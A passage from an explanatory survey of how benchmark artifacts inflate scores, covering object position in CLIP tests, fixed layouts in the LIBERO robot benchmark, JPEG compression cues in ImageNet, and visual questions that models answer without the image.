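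All 17 models scored lower on the off-center group, by 17.5 to 56.0 points. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 94.2% to 76.7%, and OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open reproduction, fell from 87.6% to 46.0%. The smaller OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 scored 10.5% off-center, well below the 25% expected by chance, so it must have been biased toward a wrong answer, probably the furniture alone.

Moving an object from "on" a table to "left of" it changes more than the object's position. An object on the floor may look smaller or be in shadow, and one under a table may be partly hidden by the legs. Captions that mention both a pot and a table may also mostly describe a pot on a table. Any of these differences could lower the score.

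Chew and colleagues therefore built GRID, a reframing test that fixes the size of the object. They took 3,000 small pictures of everyday objects, clothes and food, and pasted each one onto a textured background twice, once in the central cell of a 7 × 7 grid and once in a random cell of the outer ring. The results below are for objects that fill a single cell:

| Model | What'sUp, center | What'sUp, off-center | Gap | GRID, center | GRID, off-center | Gap |
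|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 | 3.8 |

Position alone matters, since every model lost some of its center score on GRID. But the losses are far smaller than on What'sUp, and the model with the largest loss on What'sUp has the smallest on GRID. Some of this difference comes from the low scores on GRID, which leave less room for a loss. In relative terms, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 15% of its center score on GRID and a fairly similar 19% on What'sUp. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 lost 11% on GRID and 47% on What'sUp, so most of its What'sUp loss probably comes from something other than position.

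Competition between objects is one possible explanation. Unlike GRID pictures, What'sUp pictures contain a second, larger object, and the model can base its answer on that object instead. Swapping two objects of equal size on the same background would test this directly.

Chew and colleagues attribute the bias to *pooling*, the step in which a model condenses a picture into one list of numbers, called a vector. The CLIP versions they examined divide the picture into patches and compute a vector for each. An extra element, the class token, then weights the patches and collects information from them, and the model compares only the class token's final vector with the captions. In their examples, the class token put most of its weight on the central furniture, while the patch vectors still carried information about objects near the edge. When they broke the final vector down into a weighted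 mix of concept words, "dog" was among the top concepts when the dog was in the middle of the picture but not when it was off-center.

To test the explanation, Chew and colleagues stopped the class token from giving weight to itself and scaled up its weights on the patches to compensate. Off-center accuracy on What'sUp rose by an average of 8.9 points across four models, though the two larger ones gained only 0.6 and 2.9. On GRID, the average gap barely changed, from 3.45 to 3.43 points. This is weak support for the explanation. The change multiplies every patch's weight by the same factor, so patches near the edge gain nothing relative to those in the center. The bias also appeared in models without a class token, and the paper does not settle what causes it there.

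Chatbots that accept images usually pass all the patch vectors to a language model instead of a single pooled one, so they may avoid some of this loss. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) describes an experiment that blanked out 400 regions of a composite picture one at a time to find which affected the answer. Two such models, Gemma3n and InternVL3, relied on the relevant part wherever it appeared in the picture. The paper concludes that the spatial bias in these models arises after perception.

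*CIVET* (2025) measured accuracy with an object in each cell of a 9 × 9 grid and found that the effect of position depended on the question. The model Molmo named shapes almost perfectly everywhere except in the top right corner, but it judged an object's sheen better near the center.

### What centered photographs hide

A test made of large, centered objects can favor the wrong model. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled in the holes, and pasted the objects at chosen sizes in the center or the top right corner. They compared two versions of ResNet-50, one of them trained with more data augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures). On ordinary ImageNet, the version with more augmentation scored 80.33% and the other scored 76.13%.

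With objects 112 pixels wide on backgrounds from other pictures, the augmented version scored 45.12% when the object was in the center but only 36.40% when it was in the corner. The basic version scored almost the same in both positions, at 46.58% and 46.57%. The augmented version's lower scores depend on the unfamiliar backgrounds, since it scored higher than the basic version in both positions when the objects were on their own backgrounds.

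Size had a larger effect than position. On the original backgrounds, moving a 112-pixel object to the corner lowered the basic version's score by less than 2 points, while shrinking the object to 56 pixels in the center lowered the score by 27.

The ranking of newer models can also change with the framing. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) drew boxes around the readily visible objects in ImageNet's test pictures and found that a third of the pictures contain objects from more than one class. On full pictures, the specialised classifier EVA-02 beat Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, by 91.4% to 75.4%. On tight crops of all 96,051 boxes, Gemma 4 was slightly ahead, 59.7% to 58.0%.

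The likely reason is that EVA-02 had trained on whole scenes and relied more on an object's surroundings. EVA-02 led again, by 12 points, on a subset of objects with wider crops that included as much background as possible without another labelled object. Volkov and colleagues also found that in about 10% of cases models missed the largest object but recognised a smaller one, which they say "questions the standard ImageNet evaluation preprocessing".

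A model's weakness at the edges of pictures can have little effect on its usual test score. Suppose 95% of the test pictures have a centered object, and a model gets 90% of those right but only 50% of the rest. It scores 88%. Raising its accuracy on off-center objects to 80% would add only 1.5 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. On a security camera where half of the objects are off-center, the same improvement would raise accuracy from 70% to 85%.

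## Fixed viewpoints, fixed layouts and camera traces

Besides standardising the subject's position in the frame, test makers may leave the camera in one place, start the objects from the same spots every time, or collect the pictures of one class from similar cameras. The robot benchmark LIBERO keeps its camera and layouts almost fixed, and later work has measured how much of its scores depends on that.

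LIBERO is a 2023 benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Developers usually report results on 40 of them, in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In one task, the instruction is "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and the bottle stands among other groceries. The system under test is a *vision-language-action model*, or *policy*. It receives the instruction, images from one or two cameras and usually the position of the arm, and it outputs the next few movements. LIBERO supplies 50 human demonstrations of each task for training. Evaluators then run each task many times, typically 50, and report the share of runs that reach the goal.

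LIBERO is meant to test whether a policy can find the object an instruction names and do what the instruction asks. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test repeats the training tasks. The instruction, objects, room and goal are the same, and the starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. A policy can therefore pass by replaying a memorised movement. This resembles contamination, but the fixed layout is a framing artifact because the replay would work just as well on new test runs drawn by the same rule.

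### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues changed the tasks in five ways and re-ran policies that score above 90% on the standard test. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, list the benchmark's published results next to those of their own policy, RageVLA, which they trained on varied layouts. These are the average success rates over the four groups of tasks, in percent:

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA |
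|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects look different | 93 | 91 | 96 | 72 |
| Instruction reworded | 97 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Surroundings changed | 68 | 39 | 53 | 86 |
| Objects swap places | 0 | 0 | 21 | 59 |
| Task changed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 52 |

OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% when objects swapped places, but stayed above 90% when only the objects' appearance changed. The high scores are not evidence of skill, because a replayed movement will still reach the right object when only its color has changed.

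The last row is less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A policy run this way receives the old instruction, but the simulator scores it on the new goal. When someone re-ran π0.5 with the correct instruction, its success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26%. The same fault would leave the "reworded" instructions in their original wording. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which published results the fault affects. It does not affect the tests with swapped objects, where the instruction is meant to stay the same.

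Zhou and colleagues also describe individual runs. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stands. With "xxx" as the instruction, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

A failure alone does not show what the policy did instead, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed for six policies on five tasks. After the requested object was swapped with another, five policies closed the gripper almost only at the requested object's old spot. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the requested object in 42 of 200 runs.

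They then kept the layout and asked for a different object. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, still went to the scene's usual target, so the scene alone had determined the movement. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the requested object stands in its own training scene. Asked for butter in the salad dressing scene, for example, the first three would reach for the dressing and the others for where butter had stood in training. The instruction does affect the second group, but mostly by selecting a stored location.

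Zhang and colleagues also found that π0.5 has some of the intended skill. The instruction influences its movements by two routes, one through the image, which helps locate the named object, and one that bypasses the image. Blocking the image route cut correct reaches for moved objects from 29 of 200 runs to 0, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. This count starts at 29 rather than 42 because it leaves out reaches that a stored location could explain. In the original layout, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot in that layout, so the standard score cannot distinguish a policy that finds the object in the image from one that moves to a stored location. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised success with swapped objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

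### Moving the camera and the arm

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven things: the position of the main camera, the starting pose of the arm, the object layout, the wording, the lighting, the background textures and the noise in the images. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flex-π*, compare older and newer policies on the resulting 10,030 tasks. They ran π0.5 and their own policy, Flex-π, themselves and copied the other figures from earlier publications. All are success rates in percent:

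| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Flex-π | Qwen-RobotManip-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 94.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Camera position | 13.8 | 56.4 | 76.0 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 83.9 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 86.5 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
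| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 88.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| All changed tasks | 53.6 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 88.6 | 91.4 |

On the standard test, π0 and Qwen-RobotManip-Context are 5 points apart. With a moved camera, they are 76 points apart.

The drop in the layout row looks small next to the collapse on LIBERO-PRO, partly because the row combines two changes. Fei and colleagues found that adding extra objects barely lowered the success of several policies, while moving the target lowered it much more. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one, and its success fell to nearly zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene. Without a second camera on the arm's wrist, OpenVLA-OFT lost about twice as many points when the main camera moved.

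A drop in score after the camera moves is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a gripper closing on empty air. A policy trained from one viewpoint has had little chance to learn how the image changes when the camera moves, and a factory with a fixed camera doesn't need that ability. A score from a fixed viewpoint is misleading when people take it as evidence that the robot could work in a new room.

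LIBERO-Plus also gave policies faulty instructions. For every type of change except wording, the released software built the prompt from the file name, which added labels for the camera position or starting state. When Yan and colleagues used the correct prompts, scores rose from 49.0% to 70.8% for Fast-WAM, from 78.3% to 88.6% for Flex-π, and from 84.7% to 85.7% for π0.5. Fast-WAM scores 97.6% on standard LIBERO, so the faulty prompts caused almost half of its apparent loss. The published figures for other policies may be too low for the same reason.

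### Policies trained on varied layouts

RageVLA shows how much a policy can recover when its training data no longer ties objects to places. Singh and Kanjilal cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching or grasping an object. They then moved and rotated the objects and furniture, shifting the arm's path in each phase along with the object it acted on. For training, they kept only the 132,610 new runs that succeeded in simulation. They also moved tasks to other rooms and tables and paraphrased the instructions, but did not vary the objects' colors or textures. This may explain why RageVLA does worse than the older policies when objects look different.

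When the target was moved 14 cm from its usual spot along one axis of the table, π0.5 succeeded in 59.5% of runs and RageVLA in 88.0%. The gap widened at 28 cm, where π0.5 succeeded in 10.5% and RageVLA in 86.5%. At 35 cm the rates were 0% and 44.5%, although the object was out of the arm's reach in half of those runs. RageVLA did worse along the other axis, succeeding in 49.5% of runs at 28 cm.

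Singh and Kanjilal tested whether RageVLA uses the positions it perceives by shuffling the list of object positions that its vision component passes on, leaving the camera images unchanged. Success in the standard layout fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that replayed stored movements would have kept succeeding in that layout despite the shuffling.

On standard LIBERO, RageVLA scores 96% and OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1%. A developer who chose between them on that score would pick OpenVLA-OFT, which goes to the scene's usual target regardless of the instruction. RageVLA's results come from a single training run and only from simulation with LIBERO's objects, so they don't show that it would cope with unfamiliar objects or a real kitchen.

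Some recent gains come from sources other than varied layouts. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations alone, but notes that its method does not resolve viewpoint shifts or large rearrangements. The policy in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) averages 72.7%, with 89.9% on changed layouts and only 41.5% on changed camera positions. A policy can therefore perform well when one fixed feature of the test changes and still depend on another.

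Real robots show a related problem even when the objects' positions vary. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained three policies on pairs such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm. All three were almost perfect on those pairs. When asked to rotate the banana instead, π0.5 and OTTER failed, and only the researchers' own design transferred the skill reliably. A test of only the trained pairs would have scored all three about equally.

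### Compression and camera traces

Photographs also contain regularities that people can hardly see. When software saves a picture as a JPEG file, it discards some detail, and the *quality* setting controls how much. A second setting, *chroma subsampling*, controls whether the file stores color more coarsely than brightness. Both settings leave faint patterns in the pixels. If the pictures of one class tend to come from the same website or type of camera, these patterns help predict the class.

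Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured the link between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet with *Cramér's V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. The formula is

V = √(χ² / (n · (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of pictures, and k is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. To get χ², one takes each combination of class and setting, squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected if class and setting were unrelated, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results.

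Suppose there are 100 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and 60 of the cat pictures but 40 of the dog pictures have the high quality setting. If the setting were unrelated to the animal, each of the four counts would be 50. Each differs from that by 10, so χ² = 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and V = √(8/200) = 0.2. Someone who knew only the quality setting could guess the animal correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%.

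Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 for a larger version, ImageNet-21k. Both are low, and the true associations are probably lower, because random variation alone pushes V above 0. For the 1,000-class version, which has 1.28 million training pictures, V would be about 0.03 even if JPEG settings and classes were unrelated.

To test the effect of a stronger link, they created one. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels with two kinds of chroma subsampling to get 22 settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each class. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the training set and tested it on both the original test pictures and copies recompressed by the same rule as the training set.

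As p rose, accuracy on the matching copies went up. Accuracy on the original pictures did not drop noticeably when the links were weak, but it fell further as they grew stronger. A developer who had only the matching test set would have concluded that the models were getting better at recognising objects, when they were getting worse.

This is a controlled demonstration of inflation. The two test sets contain the same photographs with the same labels, and the same trained network is tested on both, so any gap between its two scores must come from the compression. In LIBERO, moving an object may also make it harder to reach, so a gap in scores could partly reflect a harder task.

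The compression setting alone is a weak cue, but it can help a model choose between a few likely classes. With 22 settings and 1,000 classes, about 45 classes share each setting, so a model given only the setting would be right about 2% of the time even at p = 100%. But if a full model has narrowed an image to two similar dog breeds, their settings differ in 21 of 22 cases, and the setting then indicates the right breed. A partial-input baseline can therefore score low even when the same cue adds noticeably to a full model's score.

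The effect on ordinary ImageNet scores is probably small. In the experiment, V was roughly equal to p, so the natural link corresponds to a p of 5% or less, where accuracy on the original pictures had barely changed. Models trained on the ordinary pictures still pick up the traces. A simple classifier using the features of a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures identified which of six compression levels a picture had 37.3% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. Stojnić and colleagues also classified pictures by their nearest neighbors in the network's features. Accuracy differed by 2.7 points depending on whether the neighbors with the right label or those with wrong labels shared the test picture's compression.

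Camera settings also correlate with content. In a web collection of about 40 million captioned images, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained models on three samples of equal size, in which the link between topics and camera settings was weak, natural or strong. The models trained on the sample with the strong link were the most easily misled by camera type and the worst at recognising content.

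### Street View pictures in location tests

Tests of whether a model can tell where a photo was taken matter for privacy, and some use Google Street View pictures. A model could in principle recognise traces of Street View cameras instead of the place, and its score would then overstate its accuracy on people's own photos.

The closest measurement is evidence against this kind of inflation. In *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared Street View pictures of six cities with unpublished photos they had taken there. Averaged over the cities, GPT-4o named the right city for 69% of the Street View pictures and 88% of the private photos. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 69% and 77%, but almost all of that gain came from Shanghai. Without Shanghai, it scored 78% on both.

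This doesn't rule out camera traces. There were only ten private photos per city, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these showed a wider view with more context, which could hide a benefit from the Street View cameras. To isolate the camera's effect, someone would have to photograph the same spots from the same angle with a different camera.

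## Visual questions that can be answered without the image

The wording of a visual question can give away its answer. People who write questions while looking at a picture mostly ask about things that are in it, so the answer to "Is there a clock tower?" is usually yes. Question templates reuse the same objects, often with the same answer. In CV-Bench, a test of visual skills such as judging depth, Brown and colleagues found that books were the closer object in 60 of 64 questions. The wrong options can also be implausible. If a question asks what is on the stove and offers a kettle, a bicycle, a lighthouse and a cloud, a model can choose the kettle without seeing the photograph.

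### Early visual question answering

The first large dataset of visual questions had this problem. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) had online workers write about 614,000 questions on 204,721 photographs. They told the workers to ask questions that require the image and that would stump a "smart robot". Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%, and a network that received only the question scored 50.39%. Adding the image raised the network's score to only 57.75%.

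People who could not see the picture scored 40.81%, which was lower than the question-only network's score. People who could see it scored 83.30%. A network from 2015 had no more common sense than people do, so its advantage probably came from training on the dataset, where it learned the usual answers and how workers phrase them.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) measured some of these regularities. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those starting with "How many". On questions starting with "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%.

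To build a balanced second version, Goyal and colleagues showed workers each question with 24 pictures similar to the original. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model given only the question gives the same answer for both pictures, so it must get one wrong. The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions; few photographs, for example, show a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the new picture had the same answer as the original.

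On the balanced test, the question-only network fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and the best model with images fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. Goyal and colleagues concluded that existing models had learned to exploit language. The scores support this, but having the image helped about as much as before: the best model's lead over the question-only network was 12.2 points before balancing and 12.8 after. Balancing removed points that both models had earned from the question alone.

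### Frontier models without the images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, repeated the blind test on four leading models of the time: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They removed the images or video frames but left the prompts unchanged, and did not tell the models that anything was missing.

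The main measure is the *mirage score*, a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist and found that models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas license plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior in 14 models, at rates of 57.3% to 75.0%.

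Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. The model had only 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but on held-out test questions it outscored every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It is unlikely to have memorised the test, because its developer released the base model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared.

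ReXVQA is therefore highly exploitable, but this doesn't show that the frontier models exploited it. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, since they presumably had not studied 100,000 answers from the same source.

### Guessing and assuming an image

Benchmark makers often look for leaks by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in 23 when it wasn't told the image was missing and in five when it was told to guess.

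Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from obvious clues when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes there is an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes forms an internal substitute for the missing image, though their evidence is correlational. Whatever the cause, a filter that relies on explicit guessing will miss some questions that can be answered without the image, so it is safer to test models both with and without the instruction to guess and use the higher score.

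Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, perhaps because the model had learned the patterns of these datasets or had seen some of the questions. The prompts in the main experiment named the dataset for all six benchmarks, which may have raised the blind scores there too.

### Subtracting chance

Lucky guesses raise the mirage score. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test with the images and 25% without them, by guessing at random. Its mirage score is 25/60, or about 42%, even if every question requires the image. For a model that scores 40% with the images, random guessing produces a mirage score of 62.5%. On yes-or-no questions like those in VQA-RAD, it produces a mirage score of 67% for a model that scores 75% with the images. High mirage scores are therefore partly a result of weak models and short lists of options.

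A better measure subtracts chance from both scores:

corrected ratio = (blind − chance) / (full − chance)

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, used this formula to compare BLINK with the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. For one small model, the uncorrected ratios were almost the same, at 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. On BLINK, the model scored 49.3% with the images and 40.9% without them, where chance was 37.7%. The correction is imprecise when the full score is this close to chance, so the 95% interval for the corrected BLINK ratio is wide, from 0.09 to 0.45.

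Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to calculate both ratios for three of their models on three benchmarks. The table assumes a chance level of 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four options, and 20% for the other two, whose options run from A to E:

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
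| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
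| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The average falls from 63% to 47%. The models still keep much of their above-chance accuracy without the images, so the main finding holds, though the effect is smaller. *Mirage* says that blind accuracy always exceeded the accuracy gained by adding images, which would put every mirage score above 50%, but in the table Gemini 3 Pro is below 50% on two benchmarks. The table's blind figures come from the counts for B-Clean, the paper's cleaning method, which may have used a separate run.

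Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. It may make better use of the images, or it may decline to answer more often when they are missing. Refusal rates can differ greatly between models. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) removed the images from MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had filtered out questions that models could answer blind. GPT-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, compared with 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. A model that declines to answer gets no points from lucky guesses, so its blind score can fall below chance and its corrected ratio below zero.

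Benchmark makers can avoid the dependence on the full score by reporting only how far the blind score exceeds chance. *NeuroQA* (2026) calls this the *shortcut margin* and reports a margin of 24.2 points for MedBookVQA, a test based on medical textbooks. On NeuroQA's own questions about brain scans, the text-only score is 49.4% and chance is 39.5%, a margin of about 10 points. Clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 of these questions, so even a small margin can be enough to match experts on a hard test.

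### Knowledge and test statistics

A blind score combines what a model knows from pretraining with what it could learn only from regularities in the test. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual size of refrigerators. That knowledge is also useful outside the test. The tendency for books to be the closer object is a regularity in the test, and learning it helps only on questions made in the same way.

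Benchmarks differ in how much blind accuracy comes from pretraining and how much from the test's own statistics. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, without images, but Brown and colleagues found that a text-only model learned little from training on the test's other questions. This suggests that the blind answers came mostly from pretraining. The ReXVQA result probably depends more on the test's own statistics, since the small model trained on questions from the same source. Even there, the model may have learned how common each finding is, which partly reflects how common it is among patients.

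Medical benchmarks often combine images with informative text. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 80.89% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the images and 67.56% without them. If a case describes the symptoms, a good doctor could also get some of the answers without the image. Such answers reflect medical skill, but they don't show that the model can read a scan. Contamination could also raise the score without images, because a model that has memorised a published case doesn't need its image.

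### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a pruning method called *B-Clean*. The evaluator first runs every model being compared on the benchmark without images and removes each question that at least one of them answers correctly. The evaluator can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then remove any other questions that model can answer. The original models are then scored on the remaining questions with the images restored.

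Run with three models and without any optional step, B-Clean kept 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 81.0% to 72.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 68%. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

These drops can overstate the inflation, because B-Clean also removes sound questions that a model guesses correctly. If three models guess independently on a four-option question that truly requires its image, the question has only a (3/4)³ = 42% chance of being kept. With five options, the chance is 51%. The remaining questions may also be unusually hard, since all three models answered them incorrectly from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used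 in the cleaning.

The cleaned scores give some evidence about whether models use the images. A model that ignored the images would either repeat its earlier wrong answers or guess again, so it should score no better than about chance. The three models scored 67% to 73% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have used the images on many of those questions, despite their high blind scores on the full benchmark. They scored only 15% to 23% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which provides no similar evidence.

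### Changing the image

A model with a high blind score may still use images when it has them. A model asked about the color of a banana in a photograph might answer "yellow" because bananas usually are, or because it detected the color. Removing the photograph would leave the answer unchanged in both cases. Ben-Levi and colleagues label a response "mirage-like" when it is nearly the same with and without the image, but treat this only as a proxy for ignoring the image.

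A model trained without images can still need them at test time to benefit from that training. Ye and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on geometry questions with a gray canvas in place of every picture. Training raised its accuracy from 17.5% to 30.0% when the test used the real pictures, but only from 9.0% to 10.4% when the test also used gray canvases.

Results for individual questions are especially easy to misread. In their audit of MMStar, Degtiarev and colleagues found that three models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image on 303 of 1,500 questions (20.2%). Shuffling the no-image results among the questions still produced ties on 17.0% of them. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without it on only 26.

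A more direct test changes the image so that the correct answer changes too. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran this test on chest X-rays. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a finding such as pneumonia was present. For the questions about findings, they also replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, once with the same finding status and once with the opposite. If a system relies entirely on the finding, all its correct answers should change in the second case and none in the first. These are the results for the five systems that received both image and question, and for the better of two text-only controls:

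| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, opposite status | Correct answers changed, same status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

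The text-only control scored 55.3%, beating two systems that received the X-rays and the 52.0% that always answering "No" would have scored. The best system scored 68.8%, so the control reached 80% of its accuracy, much like a typical mirage score. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance from both scores lowers that ratio to 28%. The control's score also depended heavily on the mix of questions. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it usually answered "Yes", but only 46.4% on a more balanced group of 1,400.

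The swaps reveal differences between the systems that accuracy doesn't. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often under both swaps, so its changes did not depend on whether the finding was present. The top three systems used the image, but they left about half of their initially correct answers unchanged when the finding status was reversed. They may have relied partly on other features that tend to accompany a finding, such as medical devices in the image.

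Removing the X-rays would have been a poor substitute for this test. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed the top three systems random noise or a photograph of a cat, the systems said "No" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy depended only on how often "No" was correct. Qwen3-VL-32B changed nearly half of its correct answers when the finding status was reversed, but it kept 64.3% of its correct answers when given no image. The second result alone could suggest that it made little use of the X-rays.

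The mix of questions also affects comparisons with radiologists. On 200 questions with equal numbers of present and absent findings, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On another 80 questions where the finding was always present, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering "Yes" every time.

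## Wording, length and position cues in language tests

In a text-only test, the evaluator can withhold the question, the passage or one of two sentences. An early case was natural language inference, the task of judging a hypothesis against a premise. For the SNLI dataset, online workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. A quick way to contradict "Two dogs are running through a field" is to write that nobody is outside, or that the dogs are sleeping. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" therefore became clues to a contradiction, whatever the premise.

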